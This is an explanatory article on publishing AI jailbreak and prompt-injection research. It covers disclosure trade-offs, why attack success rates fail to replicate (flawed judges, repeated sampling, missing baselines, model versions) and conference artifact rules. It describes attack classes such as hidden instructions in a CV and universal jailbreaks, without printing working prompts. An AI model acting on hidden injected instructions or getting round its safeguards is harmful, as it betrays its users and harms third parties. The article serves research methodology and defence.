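# Publishing AI jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks: replicability and hazard

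## What does an attack paper contain, and why is it hard to publish in full?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, and many add filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. An attack paper is a research paper that shows a way past these safeguards and measures how often it works. Computer security researchers have long published such papers, and AI researchers have adopted the practice. But an attack on a language model is often just ordinary writing, so a reader with the full paper may be able to carry it out without programming skill or special equipment.

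### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should refuse. In a trivial case, a pupil finds a wording that gets an essay out of a school homework assistant that must not write whole essays. Researchers test for more serious harms. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, covers eleven kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation.

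In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from its user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction instead of assessing the CV.

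Prompt injection works because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form ran as a command to the database behind it. Programmers fixed this by making databases treat such text strictly as data, but language models have no equivalent fix. David C concludes that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but may never remove it.

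People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, complained in his post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that he kept seeing the first term used for the second. Official terminology doesn't help much, because the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also recognises a "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions. Using "prompt injection" only for hidden instructions avoids this confusion and reflects a real difference in who gets hurt. A jailbreaker is the model's own user and usually defeats a rule about content, so any harm comes later, from what that person does with the answer. Hidden instructions come from a third party, and NIST notes that in many cases the victim is the user. Publishing an injection can therefore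 help strangers attack people who did nothing unusual and may never notice.

How dangerous a paper is also depends partly on how many kinds of request its attack works for and, separately, how many models it works on. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, while a narrow one works for a single request or a small group of them. A reader who learns a universal jailbreak can apply it to questions the researchers never tried. Companies use this distinction in public. When a jailbreak of one of its Claude models led to a response from the US government in 2026, the developer Anthropic classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison 2026). NIST calls an attack transferable if it also works on models other than the one researchers found it on.

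The other distinction is between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on its developer's machines, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can change it overnight. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, recounts finding a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. Because the fault lay in an interface that OpenAI controlled, he gave the company 90 days to fix it before he published. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can release a more resistant version but can't recall the copies people already have. That may be a reason for greater secrecy, but people who hold the weights can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, so a jailbreak may add little to what they could already do.

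### What it means to check an attack

The main result in most attack papers is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a written rubric or another model. If researchers send a model 200 harmful requests, each reworked with the attack, and the judge counts 50 of the replies as successes, the rate is 25%.

Even that simple fraction needs a baseline, because a model sometimes answers a harmful request that nobody has disguised. Maple and colleagues put their test requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then under attack. The share of unsafe replies was 11.08% without the attacks and 18.65% with them, so the attacks account for only 7.57 percentage points of the second figure. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Rates from different papers are even harder to compare, and Chouldechova,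 Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons lack support.

What a second team needs to confirm a rate of this kind depends on the type of confirmation it wants. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body that publishes many of computing's journals and conference proceedings, defines three types. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own result. Reproducibility means that an independent group can get the same result using the original team's artifacts, which are digital objects made for the study or generated by the experiment, such as code, input data and raw results. Replicability means that an independent group can get the same result using artifacts it has developed entirely on its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains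 that ACM swapped the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in May 2020 to match usage in other sciences, so older papers may use them the other way round.

Reproducing a jailbreak result means running the original prompts and code against the same model. Replicating it means writing new prompts and code from the description and seeing whether the attack still works. A successful replication is stronger evidence than a reproduction because it shows that the result does not depend on a quirk in one team's software. Failure to replicate is much less informative, since the original claim may have been wrong or the second team may have built a weaker attack, and it is hard to tell which without the original prompts and code.

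### The layers of a paper

Authors can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, advises researchers to treat openness as a spectrum and to consider separately whether to release their insights, data, model, code and user interface. The contents of an attack paper can be separated in a similar way.

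| Layer | What it gives a checker | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The claim: this model failed, this often | A statement to dispute, but no means of testing it | News that a weakness exists and is worth looking for |
| The class of method | A way to judge whether the finding is new, and a starting point for an independent attempt | A direction to search in; little if the class is already well known |
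| The full method | Enough to attempt a replication | Most of the design work, with the building still to do |
| The code | The means to rerun the experiment and look for bugs and unstated settings | A working tool, perhaps one that adapts to other models |
| The exact prompts | The means to retest single cases and compare them with the description | An input to copy and paste, for as long as the model stays vulnerable |
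| The model's outputs | The means to check the judge's verdicts one by one | For a jailbreak, possibly the harmful content itself |

Outputs do not fit neatly into the table's order from safe to dangerous. Anyone checking whether the judge counted successes fairly needs the outputs most, because a reply can sound compliant and contain nothing useful. But if a reply does contain dangerous instructions, printing it gives them to readers who never use the model. With prompt injection, the danger is often in the hidden text instead, because an attacker could reuse it. The output may be only a log showing that a test assistant forwarded a dummy email, which is safe to print.

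Published methods have also become easier to turn into code. *Jailbreak Foundry*, a 2026 project, used AI agents to turn published attacks into running programs in 28 minutes on average, in some cases working from the paper alone. If a paper describes its method completely, withholding the code leaves perhaps half an hour of machine work for anyone who wants to run the attack. Withholding code protects more when the description also leaves out something essential, but that omission obstructs honest replication too.

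Recent papers withhold much the same material. Maple and colleagues publish their hazard categories, the broad families of attack and the resulting rates. They withhold the exact prompts, reusable templates, transformation procedures, code and detailed configurations, and reserve the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over several turns of conversation, names the general framings that succeeded, all of them already in the literature. It omits the exact wording, on the ground that precise templates could give attackers "operational uplift" without a matching benefit to research, and offers full artifacts to researchers who ask. In ACM's terms, the public cannot reproduce either paper's results and can replicate them only loosely, because an outside team can test the same class of attack but cannot know how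 close its version is to the original.

### The case for openness and the case for holding back

AI researchers first argued widely over this kind of choice in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some researchers thought the delay prudent and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of the model, argued that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed imitation.

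Computer security had debated this for far longer, and most of the field opposed secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the position to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy gets hold of the system. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker work harder, but argue that relying on secrecy as the main protection creates false confidence and keeps away outsiders who might have found the flaw. They apply the same reasoning to attack papers. A particular attack is only one way of finding a vulnerability, so suppressing the paper leaves the vulnerability there for somebody else to find. Publication also teaches other designers what to avoid.

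Carlini worked out how to steal part of a hosted language model, told OpenAI, waited for a fix and then published. A week later, another group independently published the same attack. Carlini reasons that if he had kept quiet, the next person to find the attack might have exploited it. He also thinks that a new class of flaw, unlike another bug of a familiar type, should always be made public, because fixing one system doesn't protect the others.

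All of this is compatible with disclosing in steps and eventually telling the public, which Hall and colleagues report is a widely held view among security specialists. Carlini's rule is to allow time for repair if anyone can fix the fault, and otherwise to publish quickly so that people stop relying on something broken. He once left a flaw in his university's enrolment system unpublished for four years, because students had to use the system and a warning would have protected nobody.

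Many jailbreaks are closer to that last case than to the cipher. Early warning helps when the people at risk can act on it, by changing their software or avoiding a product. A jailbreak that yields weapons instructions endangers people who do not use the model and cannot protect themselves by reading the paper. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot do much for them either. The case for withholding is strongest here, and it applies more to particular details than to the existence of the flaw. A defender who learns that a class of attack works can start building and testing defenses against it. The exact string that worked is also useful to the defender, mainly as a ready test case, but it is far more useful to an attacker without the skill to write one. Whether this holds for a given attack is an empirical question, and the answer may change as AI agents get better at filling in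 what authors leave out.

Researchers also have a scientific reason to keep benchmark attacks private. Maple and colleagues withhold their attack set partly to reduce overfitting, in which developers tune a model to the known test items and its score improves more than its safety does. Publishing the full set lets others check the benchmark, but it can also make the scores a less accurate measure of safety.

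Withholding details has drawbacks that its defenders sometimes overlook. When a paper includes no prompts, code or outputs, readers have to take its reported rate on trust, and a mistaken rate can survive until someone can rerun the test. Partnership on AI, which is sympathetic to caution, accepts that withholding key parts limits reproducibility and that vetting "trusted" readers is difficult. It also warns that a company could claim to be publishing responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property. Withholding the method doesn't remove every risk either, because, according to Partnership on AI, merely announcing that a new capability exists could be dangerous in some cases.

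The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Few security researchers object to a delay while a vendor repairs its system, and the more cautious AI papers still publish their claims and classes of method. The camps disagree about the conditions for releasing the full method, the code and the prompts. Under the older custom, anyone may read the details once the fix is out or the agreed period has run. *ADVERSA* and the MLCommons benchmark make access depend on who is asking, so a sceptical outsider without credentials is no better able to check the result a year later.

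## Why can a jailbreak success rate fail to replicate even with public code?

Publishing an attack openly does not guarantee that a second team will get the same success rate. Maple and colleagues built the MLCommons benchmark from existing attacks, usually with access to the original paper, but could not reproduce the published success rate for some of them. They offer several explanations, none of which involves a coding error. Earlier papers defined success differently, newer models may resist old attacks better, and an attack tuned on one model may not work on others.

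A success rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how many times they tried each one, which version of the model answered and how the judge scored the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, therefore treats such scores as evidence about one test procedure. A low rate with one set of prompts or one judge doesn't show that a model is robust in general.

### The test requests

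Most jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), and some papers test on as few as 40. With samples this small, chance alone can change the measured success rate substantially. If 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a second team testing 150 similar requests could easily report 45% without contradicting the first. Few papers report such an interval. In *ADVERSA*, four of 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak, which by the same calculation gives an interval from about 8% to 55%.

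Beyer and colleagues also found that researchers often test on part of a public dataset and say little or nothing about how they picked it. A second team working from the paper may not know which requests to send.

Larger samples do not help if the requests are poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in one popular dataset, so about 5% of any score on it depends on a single question. Other datasets included unanswerable questions, such as a request for a diagnosis without any symptoms listed.

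Some requests that jailbreak studies count as harmful are not. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests used in a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The comparison reported success rates above 80% in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules. Rerunning the code on the same models would probably give a similar rate, but it would still be poor evidence about safety.

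### The judge

Many early papers counted an attack as successful if the model's reply did not contain a refusal, even if the reply gave the attacker nothing useful. Souly and colleagues showed how misleading this could be when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for a translation-based attack on GPT-4. The original paper had printed the beginning of a reply that appeared to give bomb-making instructions, but when Souly's team read complete replies, they found them generally vacuous or incoherent.

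The StrongREJECT benchmark scores how useful a reply is. A judge model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, which scores zero. It rates any other reply for how specific and how convincing it is, and the score is the average of the two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by 0.01.

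Souly's team also found that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and to ordinary exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore tends to overrate these jailbreaks.

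Better scoring rules reduce this bias, but every judge still makes two kinds of error. It misses some real successes and flags some failures as successes. The second kind matters more when most attempts fail, because there are more failures to misjudge. Suppose an attack truly works on 10% of requests, and the judge catches 95% of real successes but wrongly flags 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 succeed and the judge counts 95 of them. The other 900 fail and the judge counts 90 of those as well. The reported rate is 18.5%, and almost half of the reported successes are false. In general:

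reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, the attack works half the time on both models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But it counts more failed attacks as successes on one model and misses more successful attacks on the other, so the expected reported success rates are 60% and 46%. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if it uses the same judge for both models and reports the judge's overall accuracy.

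*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on real attacks and collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, all of which a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers rated only 1,437 (about 22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and its distribution of ratings support this reading.) The labellers were not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked.

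Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of replies that the first judge had flagged as unsafe. This result doesn't measure their accuracy on all replies, because the selection excluded the many plain refusals that the first judge had passed as safe, which are easy to classify. It still suggests that a single flagged reply is weak evidence of a jailbreak. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

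Scoring rules can inflate prompt-injection success rates, even though researchers can check what an AI agent did. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, although the user's legitimate task often needed the same tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

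### Chance and repeated tries

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each try independently succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). One paper could report 10% based on single tries and another 65% based on ten, for the same attack on the same model, and both would be correct. The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

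Researchers get misleading results when they compare the two kinds of figure. Chouldechova and colleagues found a paper that reported 89% success for its own method, which varied the model's sampling settings, and 31% for an established rival. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, compared with one for the rival. A request with only a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

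A reader also can't reliably use the formula above to convert one kind of rate into the other. The 65% figure assumes that every request has the same 10% chance of success on each try. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. Chouldechova's team saw the practical effect when they varied one model's sampling settings. The single-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. Explaining this difference requires separate results for each request.

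Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model refuses every time, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of refusals. After ten tries, if the judge's errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply for 65% of the requests. The paper would then report a 65% success rate for an attack that never worked. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that depended most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags.

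The judge's verdicts may vary randomly. A red-teamer interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that scores from judges such as StrongREJECT can vary for the same prompt. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect by asking for ten verdicts instead of one and counting a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, in one case from 96% to 80%, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

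Monteuuis and his co-authors take the fall as a sign that single verdicts inflate success rates. This is only partly convincing, because the unanimity rule also throws out real successes. A judge that recognises a truly harmful reply 95% of the time would get ten verdicts in a row right only 60% of the time, if its errors were independent. The test set also had only ten requests. And the paper contradicts itself about the judge's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness. According to the introduction, raising it inflates success rates, but in the results they fall. The clearer finding is that repeated verdicts agreed when the judge's temperature was zero, though they could still all be wrong.

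### The model being attacked

Code normally calls a hosted model by name, and one name can cover several versions. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 attempts to extract a secret from each of two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one and 16.11% on the other. The rates for three versions of the later GPT-4o differed much less in absolute terms, ranging from 0.10% to 1.01%. A company can also update a model without changing its name, or retire it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiment.

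Researchers often fail to record which version of a model they used. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 that used language models in security research, including papers about attacks on the models. Of these, 53 did not describe the model precisely enough to identify it, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

Open-weight models are easier to preserve because anyone can keep a copy. But users often run compressed copies, which store the model's parameters with less numerical precision, and compression can change how well the safeguards work. On one copy of the open-weight CodeLlama 7B, Evertz's team measured a success rate of 18.21% without compression and 69.52% at the strongest compression. Two copies with the same moderate compression but different packaging gave 15.49% and 58.16%. If a paper names only "CodeLlama 7B", someone repeating the experiment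 could test a different copy and get a very different success rate.

Small choices in the surrounding software can also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack against one open-weight model under several setups that a careful researcher might choose, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. When they removed the system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message), the rate dropped to 47%.

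The judge can change in the same way if it is a hosted model. Souly and colleagues released a second version of StrongREJECT that researchers can run on their own machines, so an outside company can't alter it.

### Missing baselines

Even a stable and accurately judged success rate may be a poor measure of the attack's effect unless the plain requests get the same number of tries. In many papers, the plain request gets one try and the attack gets dozens.

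Chouldechova and colleagues tested how repeated sampling affects the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. In the original study, plain requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B with one try each. When Chouldechova's team gave the same requests 50 tries each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they give little evidence that most of these methods work better than repeating the plain request. Some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% isn't a good measure of danger.

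The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, includes the baseline by design. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models. They ranked these prompts by how many models had answered safely, and two reviewers chose 24 for each of eleven hazards. The resulting 264 seed prompts were the plain requests from which they built the attacks. They reworked the seeds with twelve attacks for the eight open-weight models, but analysed only eleven of the attacks because the automated judge could not handle the twelfth.

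The judge gives each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either makes the reply unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the second score counts.

The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies under attack. A positive gap means the attacks made the model less safe. The overall rise in unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% is a gap of 7.57 points.

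Results varied widely around that average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. The three models with negative gaps, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, were all among the five larger ones. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some of their replies. Maple's team could not tell which explanation was right. Results also differed by hazard. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

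Maple's team checked their judge against 859 replies with human labels. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The team had tuned it to miss few unsafe replies, which tends to increase false flags. The human labels are also limited, because a single reviewer labelled all but the first 40 replies. Nine reviewers agreed closely on the final verdict for those 40.

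These error rates cannot have held in the main test. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe replies would give even a perfectly safe model an unsafe rate of about 38%, but the benchmark reported rates of 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe replies in the main test than in the labelled set, which came from different seed prompts and a wider group of models. Its error rates on the labelled set therefore can't be used to correct the published rates.

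Maple's team warn readers not to treat the rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade models against a common reference. They accept that its errors may differ between models and between plain and attacked requests. If so, the Resilience Gap partly reflects the judge's errors. Outsiders cannot check this by relabelling the replies, because MLCommons shares them only with approved reviewers.

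Two of the experiment's ten chosen models also became unavailable before it finished, because the company hosting them changed its service. Both were open-weight, so losing a hosted service can interrupt a test even when the weights are public.

### What the code would and would not reveal

Complete code would expose errors caused by choices written into it. A reader could see that one method had 392 tries and the other had one, that the judge only checked for refusals, or that nobody had run the requests without a jailbreak. The code would also settle many questions about software settings. But Chouldechova and colleagues found that authors often leave the calculation of the success rate out of the code they release.

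Running the code is a weaker check than reading it. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 hidden instructions never reached the agent. The program inserted an instruction only if a text field matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise, it reported no error and still counted the run as an attack. A second team could have rerun the code and reproduced the faulty result. Shaw found the fault by comparing the code with the test data.

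Other errors can't be found in the code. Someone has to read the test requests to find bad ones. To measure the judge's error, people have to label the actual replies, including some that the judge passed as safe, because a rerun with the same judge repeats its bias. The effect of chance is visible only in repeated runs or in a record of every attempt. If a company has changed or retired a hosted model, a rerun may test a different model, and the best remaining evidence is a dated version name and the saved replies.

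Researchers can publish much of this evidence without the attack prompts. *ADVERSA* withholds its prompts but releases conversation logs and scores. In three rounds, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model assigned to write the attack refused. Gemini received no attack in those rounds, which made it look more resistant than the test had shown. The logs mark each such refusal, so a reader can find the problem without seeing the attack prompts.

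## How do research venues check attack code, and what do authors release?

Many computer security conferences run artifact evaluation, in which a committee examines the code and data behind accepted papers and awards badges to those that pass. Some of these conferences also let authors withhold material that would be dangerous to publish. Whether anyone outside the author team runs a withheld attack depends on how these two sets of rules interact.

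### How artifact evaluation works

The USENIX Security Symposium is one of the field's main conferences, and its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) lists jailbreaks and prompt injection among the attacks it covers. Authors submit anonymised copies of their artifacts with the paper, and reviewers use them when judging it. If the reviewers accept the paper, the authors move the artifacts to an archive that guarantees permanent access, such as Zenodo. A personal website or GitHub page isn't enough. A separate artifact evaluation committee then checks that the archive holds everything the authors promised and matches what they first submitted. Acceptance is conditional on passing this check.

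Authors can ask for a second, optional check of whether the code works and gives the results in the paper. At least two committee members examine each artifact. They know who the authors are but stay anonymous, and can write to the authors about installation problems. For papers submitted in February 2026, the compulsory check was due to end on 9 June and the optional one on 29 July.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, describes this kind of testing in more detail in its *Artifact Evaluation Process*. Evaluators first build the software and run a minimal example (the "kick-the-tires" stage), and authors can fix any problems that stop them. Evaluators then follow the authors' instructions to test the paper's key claims. Each experiment should take at most a day and run on public research computers where possible. If the original experiment took longer,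 the authors design a smaller one and explain why it still supports the claim.

The committee can award three badges, which USENIX's *Badges* defines and S&P describes in similar terms.

| Badge | What the committee has confirmed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The promised artifacts are in a public, permanent archive | Whether the code runs, is correct or has usable documentation |
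| Artifacts Functional | The artifacts have adequate documentation and include the key components, and the software runs | Whether it gives the results in the paper |
| Results Reproduced | Committee members used the artifacts to get the main results, within an allowed tolerance | Whether the experiment measures what the authors think it measures |

"Results Reproduced" matches ACM's definition of reproducibility, because the evaluators use the authors' artifacts. None of the badges certifies replicability, which requires a new implementation.

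The difference matters greatly for attack success rates. When Shaw repaired the prompt-injection benchmark that had failed to deliver most of its hidden instructions, one open-weight model's reported success rate fell from 62.8% to 0%. The model read the hidden instruction in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. An evaluator who ran the original code as instructed would probably have got close to 62.8%, and could have awarded the badge in good faith. Shaw warns that the corrected figure doesn't show the model is safe, because nobody had tuned the attacks against that model.

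### How well badged code lasts

A badge records that the code worked when the committee tried it. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson, 2026) examines how useful such code is to later researchers. It reports tests of 97 artifacts with badges for reproduced results, some from 2020 and others from a recent year. The artifacts came from the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) and the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC).

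The team, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, tried to find, install and run each artifact without contacting its authors, and generally stopped after an hour. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026), an article for the institute, gives the breakdown. Twelve artifacts were missing or incomplete, and another 23 needed hardware or software beyond what the study assumed most researchers would have. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running within the hour, or 44% of all 97. Only 23 of those 43 took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts that had passed evaluation were unusable four months later.

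These figures measure how easily the artifacts run more than whether they are correct. An artifact that fails within an hour might work after a day, and special hardware may have been unavoidable for the artifacts that need it. The team did not examine whether the papers' claims were true. Still, their results suggest that even open, badged code often needs its authors' help. Better packaging also can't restore access to a hosted model that its developer has retired.

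In *Living Artifacts*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) propose that research software keep changing after publication, as open-source software does. The published version would stay in the archive, while other researchers updated and extended the code on shared public computers. Each new version would link to the original and credit its contributors.

This would suit a test harness or a defense well, but it is harder to recommend for an attack. A jailbreak left unchanged after publication tends to become less dangerous as developers fix their hosted models. If volunteers kept adapting it to work on the newest models, they would help researchers compare results across years but would also be maintaining a tool for attackers.

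### Rules for withholding an attack

USENIX made sharing artifacts compulsory in 2025, when it introduced its open-science policy. According to USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who don't share their artifacts publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. For 2026, the organisers moved the deadline earlier, so artifacts must be available during review. Every submission needs an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts needed to evaluate its contribution and explains how reviewers can access them.

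The detailed rules, however, let authors withhold an artifact if they explain why in the paper and the reviewers agree. USENIX may accept the reason that attackers could use a method before defenses are in place. The call for artifacts also mentions ethical concerns and gives the example of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that nobody has yet fixed. If the reviewers disagree with the explanation, the authors must share the artifact or USENIX won't publish the paper.

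An exemption covers only the sensitive material. USENIX recommends putting that material in an archive where readers must ask permission for access, and requires authors to publish everything else. USENIX can withdraw a paper's acceptance if its authors also restrict harmless material. The exemption partly conflicts with another USENIX rule, which expects every accepted paper to qualify for the Available badge, because that badge requires public access.

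Zero-day exploits are also an imperfect analogy for jailbreaks. A software flaw stops being a zero-day once the vendor releases a fix, which ends the reason for secrecy. A jailbreak of an open-weight model may keep working on existing copies for as long as people use them. The 2026 rules don't specify when an exemption should end, and researchers who report such a jailbreak could reasonably argue that their exemption should be permanent.

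By contrast, IEEE S&P's 2026 artifact evaluation is voluntary and starts only after reviewers have accepted the paper. The committee will examine an embargoed exploit if the authors release it later, but not proprietary artifacts that will never become public. Authors can withhold some parts if they say so in advance. The committee can refuse a badge if the public version omits so much of what it tested that the remainder is not meaningful on its own.

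A jailbreak paper whose prompts must stay secret could therefore have trouble earning a badge at S&P, but that would be the only penalty. USENIX has a stricter publication rule but is more willing to test attacks that will stay secret, since authors who can't release an artifact may still apply for its Functional and Reproduced badges.

ACM CCS, the Conference on Computer and Communications Security, requires every 2026 submission to include an Open Science appendix and an explicit reason for anything the authors withhold. Accepted reasons include the danger of releasing an attack method too early. CCS encourages authors to supply partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts so that reviewers can at least assess the method. For a jailbreak paper, authors might release the complete test code with harmless requests in place of the dangerous ones. Reviewers could then look for errors in the scoring,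 but they could not confirm the reported success rate. Papers that raise ethical concerns also need a section weighing risks against benefits, and CCS refers authors to USENIX's guidelines for this.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, relies on a checklist that authors complete and publish with their paper. In it, they state whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results and whether the code and data are open. If the code and data aren't open, authors can say so and give a short reason. According to NeurIPS, reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

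NeurIPS expects authors to provide some reasonable way of checking the results, such as detailed instructions, access to a hosted model or another method suited to the work. This is sensible for most machine learning papers, but detailed instructions are an awkward substitute for code in a jailbreak paper, because everyone can read them, while code can be kept in a restricted archive. AI agents can now turn many published descriptions into working attacks within half an hour, so authors who publish instructions instead of code may give away much of what they meant to protect.

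None of these rules comes with figures on how many authors claimed an exemption or how many claims reviewers refused. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers examine the reasons closely or accept nearly all of them. USENIX could publish the totals each year without revealing anything about the attacks.

### What attack authors release

The closest thing to a survey comes from a neighbouring field. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, which they have since updated, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that carry out hacking attacks on their own. Their results for code release were:

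- 21 papers (39%) released their code.
- Six (11%) did not release the full code but printed offensive prompts.
- Four (7%) withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons.
- 23 (43%) did not mention whether the code was available.

Authors in this sample seldom gave safety as a reason for withholding code, and many gave no information. Happe and Cito also found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step to prevent it. None of the nine papers that deliberately bypassed a model's safeguards mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's developer.

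The survey covers only what authors wrote, so some authors may have released code or contacted companies without saying so. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules. Hacking agents differ from jailbreaks, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to what jailbreak authors do. Disclosure statements in recent jailbreak and prompt-injection papers show a wide range of choices, but there are too few examples here to tell how common each one is.

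Some authors publish everything. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of attacks on models that write code, comes with its prompts, the models' outputs, the scoring scripts and the exact model versions and settings. All the models were open-weight and ran on the researchers' own machines, so another team can repeat the experiment without depending on a company. The researchers did not contact vendors, reasoning that the behaviour was common to many open-weight models rather than a flaw in one deployed product.

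*ADVERSA* gives a similar reason for not contacting vendors, namely that the kinds of attack it used were already well known. Its author still withheld two of the five test objectives as well as the prompts, which researchers can request. Authors who agree that they have no new flaw to report can therefore make opposite decisions about publishing their prompts.

*ADVERSA*'s arrangement is also less restrictive than it first appears. The released materials reportedly include the model the author trained to write the attacks. If so, withholding the original prompts offers limited protection, since other people can use the model to produce new ones. Releasing the model would also make the study easier to replicate. Only "verified" AI safety researchers can access the withheld objectives, but the paper does not explain who verifies them or how.

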